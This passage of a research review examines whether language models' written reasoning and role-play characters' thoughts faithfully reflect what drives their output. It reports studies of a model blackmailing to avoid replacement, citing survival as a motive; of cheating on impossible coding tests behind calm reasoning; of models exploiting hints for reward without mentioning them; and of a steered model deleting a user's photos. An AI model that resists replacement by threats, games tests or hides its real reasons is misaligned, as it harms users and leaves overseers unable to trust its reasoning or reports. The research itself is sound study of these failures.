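The two studies may disagree because of what happened after the insertion. Macar and colleagues let the model continue reasoning, which could override the inserted sentence, while Okcu and colleagues required a move immediately. Macar and colleagues' figures support this explanation, since handwritten sentences changed the model's immediate plan almost as often as its own sentences did (65 and 67 percent of the time in the blackmail scenario) but had far less effect on the outcome. A character's line usually follows its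 thought directly, so Okcu and colleagues' grid experiment is the closer comparison. But the sentence inserted in that experiment explicitly recommended a move, and a feeling such as shame is compatible with more possible lines.

### Deleting or shortening the thought

A second test shortens or replaces the thought. The researcher resamples the line after the complete thought, after a shortened version, and after neutral text of the same length, then calculates D for each pair. Neutral text is a better comparison than a blank because, when the prompt calls for a thought, leaving it out is itself unusual. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares complete reasoning, truncated reasoning and filler in this way to separate the effect of the reasoning's content from the effect of having any reasoning there.

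Shortening a thought can also show which part of it affects the spoken line. Cutting Ethan's thought to "I feel ashamed" keeps the emotion but removes the reason for it. If his lines stay the same, the reason did not affect them.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran an early set of such experiments on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model, using eight multiple-choice tests. They cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the model's answers with and without reasoning differed more than 60 percent of the time. On three tests of school science, they differed less than 10 percent of the time. The model got 96 percent of the easiest science questions right without reasoning, so reasoning could add little. When the researchers instead replaced one sentence of the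 reasoning with a mistake, the eight tests ranked in a similar order.

Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy over leaving it out, so the benefit came from the content of the reasoning, not from the extra computation that comes with a longer input.

On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet cutting the reasoning short changed more answers than on any other test except AQuA. Reasoning can therefore change a model's answers without making them better on average. Similarly, CoSER's models gain about two points when they write thoughts, but that gain is a poor measure of how much the thoughts change what the characters say.

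Deleting the reasoning can also reveal a tendency that exists without it. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), four models judged sources with their reasoning switched on and off. In both settings, they responded to language about methods and hardly distinguished possible statistics from impossible ones. If these models had given reasons for trusting a source, those reasons could not have caused this failure.

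Long traces are harder to interpret because a model can settle on its choice well before the trace ends. Okcu and colleagues interrupted their model at many points during 1,276 decisions and made it choose a move each time. In the median case, its choice stopped changing about halfway through the trace. Deleting the second half of such a trace would have little effect on the choice, even if the first half determined it.

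### A stated motive with almost no effect

Macar and colleagues used deletion to test a motive that the model states. In the blackmail scenario, four reasoning models sometimes wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reader would naturally take as the reason for the threat.

The researchers collected 20 traces from each model that ended in blackmail. For each sentence in a trace, they removed it and had the model continue from that point 100 times. Models often bring a deleted idea back a few sentences later, so the researchers repeated the removal until the idea no longer returned. They then compared the distributions of outcomes with and without the idea, using a measure that is 0 when the two are identical. The difference was between about 0.001 and 0.003 for statements about survival, and larger for sentences that planned the threat.

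This experiment is the closest evidence we have on whether a stated motive leads to an act. It shows that writing the motive down made almost no difference to the model's decision, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring motives from what a model writes. But the scenario stayed in the prompt throughout, so the threat to the model's survival may still have affected the decision in some other way.

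### Planting a cause and counting the mentions

The third test starts from a cause that the researcher controls.

1. Add something to Ethan's input that should make him refuse more often, such as a sentence in his profile saying that his brother once lent him money and never let him forget it.
2. Have the model write 100 turns with the sentence and 100 without it, including the thoughts.
3. Check that refusals become more common.
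4. Count how many of the thoughts before a refusal mention the brother.

In another invented example, refusals rise from 20 to 50, and 24 of the 50 thoughts mention the brother. The simple rate is 48 percent. But Ethan would have refused about 20 times anyway, so the new sentence accounts for only about 30 refusals. If all 24 mentions belong to those 30, the rate is 80 percent. If the other 20 refusals all mention the brother too, only 4 mentions are left for the 30, and the rate is 13 percent. The test can be much less precise than a single percentage suggests. Exam questions reduce this problem because researchers can set the model to vary as little as possible and compare its answers to the same question with and without a hint.

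Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they planted cues such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or an expert's suggestion. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the written explanations never mentioned them.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models. They added six kinds of hint to academic multiple-choice questions from the MMLU and GPQA datasets. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. In a separate experiment, reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, but the models mentioned doing so in less than 2 percent of cases.

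Young repeated the main experiment on 12 open models with 498 questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a written hint led the model to switch to that answer, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint.

| Hint | Cases | Acknowledged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer before" | 650 | 35.5 |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9 |
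| An answer key in the question's data | 1,531 | 69.9 |
| What the grading software expects | 2,829 | 77.7 |
| A stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4 |

The overall rate was 69.7 percent, ranging from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged hints least often when the hints worked by social pressure. This matters for role play, where characters respond mostly to what other people say and expect.

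DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent here and 39 percent in Anthropic's study, but these rates are not evidence that models have become more honest since 2025. Young attributes the gap partly to more explicit hints and a broader standard for acknowledgment. The standard alone can change the rate greatly. For the professor's opinion, a second procedure that began by searching for phrases such as "professor believes" gave a rate of 97.3 percent instead of 53.9. Many traces apparently contain a mention of the professor but no acknowledgment that the opinion decided the answer.

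Young also searched the traces and final answers for words connected with the hint. About 87.5 percent of the traces contained them, but only 28.6 percent of the answers. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. A character's thought is usually part of the reply, which comes after the trace. If the same pattern holds for these thoughts, a cause that appears openly in the trace may be missing from the thought.

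### A thought can pass on a cause it does not name

A missing mention does not prove that the reasoning was irrelevant. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a short text has to leave things out, and that researchers have confused incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. They separate two routes from a hint to an answer. In the terms of this example, let p(x, m) be the probability that Ethan refuses given input x and thought m. Let x* be the input with the sentence about his brother, and m* a thought the model wrote after reading it. Then

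direct effect = p(x*, m) − p(x, m)

indirect effect = p(x, m*) − p(x, m)

To measure the direct effect, the researcher adds the sentence but keeps the old thought. To measure the indirect effect, they remove the sentence and keep only the thought it produced. Suppose Ethan refuses 20 percent of the time at first, 28 percent with the sentence and the old thought, and 42 percent with the new thought alone. The direct effect is 8 points and the indirect effect is 22, so most of the brother's influence comes through the new thought. This can happen even if the thought doesn't mention the brother. It might be only "I feel uneasy about taking his money".

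Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects of this kind in three small models. When a hint giving a professor's opinion changed the answer and the reasoning did not seem to mention it, the reasoning still pushed the model toward the professor's answer after the hint was removed. The direct effect of the hint on the answer was generally stronger when the question's data contained the answer outright, as if the model had taken the answer and then written reasons for it. However, the judge that looked for mentions of the hint missed about two thirds of them when checked against the researchers' own labels, so some of the supposedly silent reasoning may have mentioned it.

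Macar and colleagues avoided that weakness by picking the silent traces by hand, one for each of 40 questions. They removed the hint from each question, added the first sentence of its trace, then the first two sentences, and so on, and had the model finish each version 100 times. The hinted answer usually became more common gradually, with no single sentence responsible. The hint also seemed to make the model less likely to reconsider, since the word "Wait" appeared 30 percent less often.

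Zaman and Srivastava's other argument is weaker. They sampled many traces for each question and counted a success if at least one mentioned the hint. With the professor's opinion, one model reached nearly 90 percent after 16 attempts. But if each trace independently mentions the hint with probability q, the chance of at least one mention in k attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If q, the chance that a single attempt mentions the hint, is only 0.13, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentions it is 89 percent. This high figure shows that the model can mention the hint. For someone reading Ethan's one thought before his one line, the relevant probability is still q.

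### What changes when the text belongs to a character

Few researchers have run these tests on character thoughts. Role-play projects more often ask a judge whether the thought is consistent with the line, as in the scoring guide from *EvolvingWorld* (2026).

The closest large experiment removes the character's profile instead of the thought. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models continue 40 stories from partway through. At 3,846 decisions, they also had the model choose with only the character's name, location and factual memories. A judge rated how hard the character pushed, on a five-step scale from giving way to crossing a line by force or deceit. In about three quarters of cases, the choice made without the profile was one the profile would allow, and the profile changed the outcome in fewer than one case in five. If Ethan refuses Liam's money and, in his thought,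 attributes this to the pride described in his profile, the model might well have had him refuse without that profile.

A smaller example shows a thought with no apparent effect. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) repeats a classic experiment in which people were paid either one dollar or twenty to say something they did not believe. In the original, those paid one dollar later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid twenty did (1.35 compared with −0.05). Psychologists explain this as a way to reduce the discomfort of having lied for so little. The simulated people acknowledged the conflict in their thoughts but did nothing to relieve it, and their ratings were −3.7 and −4.0.

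Results from exam questions may not carry over to characters. In an exam, a hint has to pull the model away from the answer it would otherwise give, which is often the correct one. Ethan can accept or refuse Liam's money and stay in character, so a slight push may be enough, and thoughts could have larger effects in role play than in exams. But a model can also write a good reply to Liam without working anything out first, as with the easy science questions, where the reasoning hardly mattered.

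Concealment makes the replacement test harder to interpret. If Ethan resents Liam but hides it well, he may say the same polite sentence after a resentful thought as after a grateful one. D would then be close to zero because the model is playing him properly. The researcher could keep each thought in Ethan's input and let the conversation run for several more turns, since resentment may show only when Liam asks for something in return.

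Counting mentions has a similar problem. Suppose the researcher makes Ethan refuse more often by adding sample dialogues in which people turn down help. Ethan does not know that these dialogues exist, so mentioning them in his thought would identify the cause correctly but break character. Planting the cause inside the story, as with the brother, solves only part of this problem. Under the scoring guide that Xu and colleagues used in training, thoughts should keep the character's biases and blind spots, without an unrealistic level of self-awareness. A model playing a proud man who doesn't realize that pride makes him refuse should therefore leave pride out of the thought, so playing him better lowers its score on the test.

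### Whether the reasons are rationalizations

Social scientists often read a simulated person's thoughts as a record of how it decided. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), in which models play a repeated game of cooperation and attack, counts it as an advantage that researchers "can directly observe the strategic arguments agents make to themselves before acting". In one log, Claude Sonnet holds back in the first round and explains that it wants to signal cooperation.

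Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) object to this way of reading in *Position: Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought*. They argue that models typically construct their reasons afterwards from patterns in language, without an underlying set of beliefs from which the reasons follow. A researcher who changes an assumption, say by putting residents in charge of a surveillance program, may get the same opinion in new words. The simulation then cannot show how people would respond to a change in policy, even if every answer sounds reasonable.

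They also consider the obvious reply that people rationalize too, so a simulated person who does the same may be realistic and good enough. They answer that human justifications, however flawed, still draw on memories, values and ideas about cause and effect. Nisbett and Wilson's studies suggest this is too generous to people.

A survey experiment gives the criticism better support. Pandey and Jajoo (2026), in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, asked 94 women in India to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy each of three sunscreens, and to explain each rating. Adding the women's reasons to a statistical model reduced its average error in predicting the ratings from 0.86 to 0.63 points. On 30 difficult cases, the error was 1.28 with the women's own reasons, 1.76 with no reasons and 2.28 with reasons a language model wrote for them. The simulated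 reasons increased the error largely because the language model repeated the product's selling points. For example, one woman doubted that plant-based ingredients would protect her, while simulated reasons tended to count such ingredients in the product's favor.

The women also wrote their reasons after giving their ratings, so some of the reasons may have been rationalizations, but they were still informative. The timing of a reason therefore matters less than whether it varies with what the person does.

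Text that comes before a decision can change it, as the grid and blackmail experiments show, so it is wrong to describe character thoughts in general as made up afterwards. A game writer can use a thought that steers the spoken line, even if it leaves out half of the causes, because editing the thought gives the writer control over what the character does. Researchers can also use such thoughts to generate ideas. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) accepts that a merely believable simulation may be adequate for brainstorming and prototyping, but not for working out what would happen in untried conditions.

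Developers can also train a model to depend on its thought, which could make that dependence less informative. *Why2Speak* multiplies the reward for a correct decision by 1.3 when the full reasoning leads to a different decision than a shortened version does. A model could earn this bonus by delaying its decision until the last sentence, whatever reasons it gave before that.

A simulation can predict how a new privacy setting will affect teenagers' posting only if the setting changes what the simulated teenagers think and those thoughts change whether they post. Replacing the thought tests only the second effect. To test the first, the researcher has to add the setting to the scenario, let the model write new thoughts, and see whether the fear of being judged becomes less common. If the simulated teenagers still write that they fear friends who can no longer share their posts, the prediction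 will be wrong, even if their thoughts strongly affect what they do.

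## Comparing written thoughts with the model's activations

Tests that replace, delete or plant text would miss a state inside the model that changed Ethan's line directly rather than through his written thought. To look for such a state, researchers have to work with the activations.

A language model processes each token in a series of layers (32 in Llama 3 8B). Each layer takes a list of several thousand numbers for that token, changes it and passes it on. Below, h stands for this list at one layer and one token.

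### Reading, copying and adding

A probe reads a property from h. To build one for shame, a researcher records h for many passages in which a character is ashamed and many in which he is relieved. Software then finds weights w and a constant b that make

p(ashamed) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

close to 1 for the ashamed passages and close to 0 for the relieved ones. (The dot means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding up the results.) The researcher then tests the probe on new passages.

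A probe that passes this test shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. The early layers also keep much of the text's wording, so a probe on those layers may only be detecting words that ashamed characters use, such as "burden" and "sorry".

Sofroniew and colleagues had a similar problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They trained a probe to identify which of 15 emotions a speaker felt, even if the speaker was hiding it. A researcher studying Ethan would want a probe like this. On new dialogues with hidden emotions, it was right 76 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent by chance. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest scores had little emotional content. They suspect that the probe had learned quirks of the training dialogues.

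Copying activations from one run into another can test whether the model uses them. The researcher runs the same scene twice, once with a profile that makes Ethan proud and once without it, then copies h from the first run into the second at one layer and token. If Ethan now refuses Liam's money more often, something in the copied activations affects refusals. But this copies everything stored at that point, including topic and tone, so the result is better evidence that information at that layer and token affects refusals than that pride does.

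Adding a direction is more selective. The simplest direction is a difference between two averages:

v = (average h when ashamed) − (average h when relieved)

In steering, the software replaces h with h + αv during a new run, where α sets the strength. If refusals become more common as α rises, the direction can influence refusals. It may not be what normally causes them, because steering may have pushed the model into a state it would never reach by itself. A large enough push in any direction also disrupts the text, so the experiment needs random directions for comparison.

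### Recovering beliefs, desires and intentions from a dialogue

In *CoSToM*, Li, Shi and Deng (2026) tested whether speakers' mental states can be recovered from the activations of a model reading their conversation. One copy of the model read a negotiation over food, water and firewood, or an attempt at persuasion. They then inserted that copy's activations from one layer into a second copy, which had to identify what each speaker believed, wanted or intended without seeing the text. The model did not play either speaker or write any thoughts.

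The table shows how often Llama 3 8B gave the right answer about the first speaker in the negotiations, in percent.

| Layer copied | Belief | Desire | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ("base") | 19.6 | 39.8 | 18.0 |
| 0 | 24.1 | 37.4 | 12.7 |
| 2 | 25.0 | 40.8 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 23.2 | 39.0 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 22.4 | 5.8 |
| 15 | 9.6 | 8.4 | 7.3 |
| 24 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 4.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models encode mental states mainly in their early layers, but a simpler explanation fits the results equally well. At layer 0, the first layer, h is still close to the words. The second copy therefore receives something like the text and can work out the answer in its own later layers. Its scores there are about the same as in the base row, which seems to show how well the model does when it answers from the dialogue directly. By layer 24, the first copy is preparing to predict the next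 token, and the second copy may be unable to use h in that form. A useful control would be to ask about wording, such as which item a speaker mentioned first. If accuracy fell at the same layers, the pattern would have nothing to do with mental states.

They also suggest that beliefs, desires and intentions develop in that order, because Llama's scores for the persuader peak at layers 2, 4 and 6. But each peak is only about one point above the next-best layer, and Qwen2.5 7B's peaks come in a different order.

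In a second stage, Li and colleagues trained the early layers of the reading copy to make the other copy answer correctly. Accuracy on the first speaker's desires at layer 24 rose from 2.4 to 51.5 percent. Because this stage trained on labeled answers, the gain shows what the layers can learn to represent rather than what they represented before. When the other copy used the improved activations to write the next line of a negotiation, human judges scored its grasp of the speakers' minds at 0.49 out of 1, up from 0.17. Standard training on the same data reached 0.31. Changing how the model represents speakers can therefore change what it writes for them, although the training may also have improved other things.

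An earlier experiment by Zhu and colleagues (2024) gives better evidence that models use what they represent about beliefs. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they trained probes on two 7-billion-parameter models reading false-belief stories. The models represented the protagonist's belief separately from what the reader knows to be true, and steering the models along the probes' directions changed their performance, even on tasks the probes had not been trained on. Bortoletto and colleagues found that the representation of the protagonist's belief is the more fragile of the two and can shift with prompt changes that should not matter.

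### Whose emotion the model represents

When Ethan thinks that Liam is annoyed, a probe that detects annoyance could be responding to Ethan's mood, Liam's, or just the topic. Sofroniew and colleagues studied this ambiguity using activation directions for 171 emotions. For each emotion, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt it. To get each direction, the researchers averaged the activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions.

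The researchers also generated dialogues in which each speaker had a separate, randomly chosen emotion. The model used one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and a nearly unrelated set for the other speaker's. Neither set was specific to the Assistant, and the directions were much the same when the researchers replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2". This suggests that Claude would represent Ethan's shame during his turn in much the same way as the Assistant's shame during its own.

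The directions are also local, in that they follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words. When the text mentions a person again, that person's emotion becomes active again. A researcher who wants to know what Ethan feels should therefore measure activations just before Ethan speaks. In ordinary chats, activations just before the Assistant's reply correlated at 0.87 with the emotion in the reply, compared with 0.59 for activations at the end of the user's message.

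Emotions may be shared across characters, and a played character isn't necessarily separate from the Assistant in every respect. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, in three settings: answering as the Assistant, playing one of four characters (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and writing a story about a character. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks h down into a few active features, many of which match a recognizable concept.

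At the three layers examined, 30, 44 and 24 features were clearly active in both the Assistant and role-play settings, but only 1, 7 and 4 were clearly active in both the Assistant and story settings. Strengthening certain early features made the model break character and comment on how it would play the part, even after it had replied in character. At the two later layers, the features that bring out the Assistant were inactive in stories but partly active in role play.

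This could matter for how researchers elicit thoughts, because a prompt that says "You are Ethan" may keep more of the Assistant persona active than a request for a story about Ethan, which might make his thoughts more considerate or more orderly. Danilov and colleagues did not test thoughts, and they created their characters with one-line prompts. About 60 percent of the features they found only in stories were just involved in starting a story, so the gap between role play and stories is smaller than the counts suggest.

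### What the character believes and what the model treats as true

The separation between character and model is clearer for beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a truth probe on 1,600 statements and applied it to models playing 15 historical figures. They compared false statements that the figure would have believed with false statements on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that a substance called the aether carries light waves.

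Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on in-character answers raised the scores of falsehoods the character believed by only 0.05, on a scale where a typical false statement scores 0 and a typical true one scores 1. When challenged, the model stood by these falsehoods only 14 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for true statements that the character would also have believed.

The model seemed to represent what the character would believe along a direction almost exactly at right angles to the one for truth. This direction separated falsehoods the character would accept from those he would reject, though it may partly reflect how old-fashioned a claim sounds. Still, a truth probe would be the wrong tool for checking Ethan's written belief that Liam is angry, because it would measure the model's own view.

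Deeper training weakens this separation. Sturgeon and colleagues also used Open Character Training, which teaches a model a written description of a character's voice and worldview, then trains it on descriptions it wrote of itself in character. This raised the probe's score for the believed falsehoods by 0.12, and the model defended them 62 percent of the time. The change in score was clearest in the larger of two models. A character that a user prompts and one that a company trains into a model may therefore produce different activations, even if their written thoughts read alike.

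### Emotion directions that change behavior

Sofroniew and colleagues also steered an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail scenario, where it plays an AI named Alex that is about to be replaced. Without steering, Alex used blackmail 22 percent of the time. Adding the "desperate" direction at 5 percent of the usual size of the activations raised this rate to 72 percent, and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero. When the direction was added, Alex's private reasoning also became frantic, and Alex described blackmail as the only way to survive.

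The same "desperate" direction affected the text differently in a coding task with tests that no honest solution could pass. Claude cheated on one problem 30 percent of the time without steering and every time with the direction added, but its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. Subtracting the "calm" direction also made it cheat every time, and this did show in the text, as capital letters and broken-off sentences.

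Alex's reasoning would have given a reader some warning, unlike the coding transcript. If a played character works the same way, a calm written thought is weak evidence that nothing like desperation affected what the character says. The experiments do not show whether Alex's frantic reasoning helped cause the blackmail or only accompanied it, because nobody gave the frantic text to an unsteered copy of the model.

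### Planting a concept and asking what the model notices

If a model could detect its own internal states, it might use them when writing a thought. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether a model could detect a known concept planted in its activations. To get a direction for "dust", he recorded the model's activations after "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added the direction to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything.

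Lindsey set four conditions for introspection. The model's report must be accurate, depend on the state it describes, and not be inferred from the model's own earlier output. The model must also have registered that it is in the state, so saying an injected word such as "dust" on impulse doesn't count. The fourth condition is the hardest to test, and Lindsey had only indirect evidence for it. He counted a response as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before it mentioned the word.

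Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time at the best layer and strength. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Injecting concepts also didn't make it answer yes more often to unrelated questions, so the injections weren't simply making it agreeable.

In most trials, the model failed to identify the injected concept. Sometimes it denied noticing anything even as the concept shaped its answer. Given "ocean", for example, it replied that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". If the injection was too strong, the concept dominated the reply. Explaining the experiment to the model also helped a great deal. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept. The prompt for Ethan's thoughts also lacks such an explanation.

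Another of Lindsey's experiments is relevant to asking for a character's thought after the line. He started Claude's reply with an out-of-place word, such as "bread", and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called the word an accident, but it tended to accept the word as intended if he had added the direction for "bread" to its activations before the word appeared. Claude apparently checked the word against its earlier activations as well as the text. A character's explanation of a line may therefore draw on the model's internal state, but an experimenter can also lead the model to claim a line the experimenter wrote.

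In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) summarizes their results as showing that the models could detect an anomaly but often made up which concept it was. Similarly, a strong state in a character might lead to a thought about the wrong feeling.

A model can also hold more information than it reports. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters usually denied that anyone had planted a concept, even though its activations contained clear signs that it had detected one. These signs faded in the last layers. When the researchers gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, reported detection rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage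 points.

### Ratings of states that arise in conversation

*Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) studied states that arise in ordinary conversation, rather than artificially planted concepts. It used probes to measure how happy, interested, focused and impulsive a model seemed. Across 100 ten-turn conversations, the researchers asked eight small and medium-sized models to rate each state from 0 to 9, and compared the ratings with probe readings from before and after the question.

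Where the ratings and probes were clearly related, the probe explained 2 percent of the variation in ratings when read before the question and 13.6 percent when read after it. The question shifted the probe readings by a median of about three standard deviations. A question about the length of the last reply shifted them just as much, so any interruption may have this effect. Either way, if a researcher asks for Ethan's feelings at every turn, the written thought may describe a state that the request helped to create.

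Steering along a state's direction moved the ratings the expected way in 25 of 32 cases, so the models used these directions when they answered. But a rating was most closely related to the probe for its own state in only 9 of the 32 cases. One Llama model's happiness rating followed its "interested" probe far more closely than its "happy" one.

### Whether a model predicts itself better than an outsider can

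Psychologists' best evidence against self-reports was that outsiders gave the same explanations as the people involved. Researchers can test models similarly by comparing how well a model predicts its own behavior with how well another model predicts it. Martorell and Bianchi report that Binder and colleagues (2025) found that models predict themselves better. This advantage is evidence of private access only if the other model has had enough examples of the first model's behavior to learn from.

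A second model could study many lines that Llama had already written for Ethan and predict whether he will accept Liam's money. Llama would make its own prediction in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the prediction could not influence Ethan's next line. If Llama did no better than the second model, an informed outsider could have supplied everything in its account of Ethan. More accurate predictions from Llama would show that it has some access to what it will do, but not that its stated reasons were right.

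### Pain that models act on but do not name

Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, combined most of these methods in one experiment. He used a direction that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found to separate descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other bad feelings. He added this direction, or one for sadness or fear, to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen2.5 models while they did neutral tasks, then asked the models what had changed. He also showed the altered answers to the same model without the added direction, to test how much it could infer from the text alone.

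The models almost never named pain. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model never did in 2,880 trials. In the smaller models, only one condition produced any correct answers, with 4 out of 120, and the text alone produced 3. Yet a probe at the point where the report began told pain from sadness at least 98 percent of the time. The direction also affected what the models did. When the 32-billion-parameter model had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 percent of trials with the pain direction and 16 to 29 percent with the sadness direction.

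After training on 80 tasks, the models named the planted emotion correctly on all 40 new tasks, even though the text was identical in every condition. But when Ferrara tested directions left out of training, the models named them correctly at most 6 percent of the time. Removing the models' trained tendency to deny feelings did not make them name pain either.

An unsteered copy of the model recognized pain better than the steered model itself did. The copy read the answers written under the strongest pain direction and recognized pain in 15 to 79 percent of them, depending on the version of the model. If the steered model had private access to its own states, it should have done better than the copy.

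The label "pain" may not fit this direction well. When Llama completed sentences about how it felt under this direction, it wrote words such as "guilty" and "ashamed", but never a word for physical pain. If the direction is closer to self-blame, a model that fails to call it pain is not entirely wrong. But a poor label cannot explain why the models mostly said that nothing had changed.

Results were somewhat better for other states. With the direction left on during the question, the smaller Qwen model named fear in 37 percent of its reports at the highest strength. It named fear in only 8 percent of cases when it judged someone else's neutral text in the same condition, so a general tendency to write about fear doesn't fully explain the reports. There were also slight traces of joy and calm in some models' answers.

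### The same experiment on a played character

A version for Ethan would start at the moment when Liam offers to pay his bills.

1. Build directions for shame and relief from other characters' scenes, and check them on new scenes that don't name the emotion.
2. Read both at the point where Ethan's thought begins, then have the model write the thought and the line 100 times.
3. Add the shame direction and have it write 100 more of each.
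4. Keep one of the original thoughts and add the direction only while the model writes the line.
5. Give a thought written under the direction to an unsteered copy, and have that copy write the line.
6. Repeat with random directions that disrupt the text equally, and have the steered model write thoughts for Liam too.

Steps 4 and 5 separate the state's direct effect on the line from its indirect effect through the thought, as in the test with the sentence about Ethan's brother. Suppose Ethan refuses 20 percent of the time at first, 45 percent with the direction added and the old thought kept, and 30 percent with the new thought but no direction. The direct effect is 25 points and the indirect effect is 10. A reader who saw the thought and the line change together would probably credit the thought with the whole change, although most of it did not come through the thought.

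If Liam's thoughts also become ashamed in step 6, the direction is affecting everything the model writes, and Ethan's ashamed thoughts are not a report about Ethan. If Ethan's spoken line changes but his thoughts don't, the result resembles Claude's calm cheating. If only his thoughts change, they may have no effect on what he says, or he may be hiding his shame well.

No published study seems to have done all of this with a played character. Ferrara's study includes most of the parts, but his models answered as assistants and reported after finishing a task. The blackmail experiment has a character with private reasoning and a state that researchers changed, but it lacks steps 4 and 5.

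### Three readings of a character's thought

On one reading, the thought is only fiction. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a philosophical review, points out that an actor keeps track of an injured character's pain without being in pain. A model has to do something similar to write Ethan well, so we should expect activations that represent his shame. If they match his thought, the model has written down what it inferred about him, as a novelist would. This reading also explains why the emotion directions are the same for any speaker, and why a model can speak as Darwin without treating his claims as true.

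On a second reading, the written thoughts are partial reports of functional states, meaning internal states that affect behavior in something like the way an emotion affects a person's. The steering results support this reading because the "desperate" direction changed both what Alex wrote and what Alex did. An actor's idea of his character's despair does not usually change how he behaves offstage. However, Claude was still playing Alex, so both the reasoning and the threat may belong to the performance. The coding task is harder to explain as performance because Claude had no desperate character to play, but Claude reported no such state in its text there.

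A third reading is that accuracy depends on the state, the model and the question. Ferrara's models sometimes named fear but almost never named pain, and adding one document made Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' model far better at detection. This reading fits the introspection experiments best. If it is right, a researcher would have to test thoughts about shame separately from thoughts about anger, and repeat the tests for each new model. Nobody has yet shown that a played character's thoughts about any state pass such a test, so it is still safer to assume that Ethan's thoughts are fiction.

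None of these findings settles whether the model feels anything. *Do bots feel bad?* describes what would count as evidence for even a functional version of pleasant and unpleasant states. Such states should make a model seek more of some things and less of others, and lead it to change its own state, as a person takes a painkiller for a headache. Sofroniew and colleagues found that both the "happy" and the "sad" directions reduced blackmail, which one would not expect if pleasantness drove the behavior. The review examined three studies of such states, and none had tested whether a model acts to change its own internal state. Even if a model did, that would leave open whether it has experiences, since a state can function like pain without being felt.
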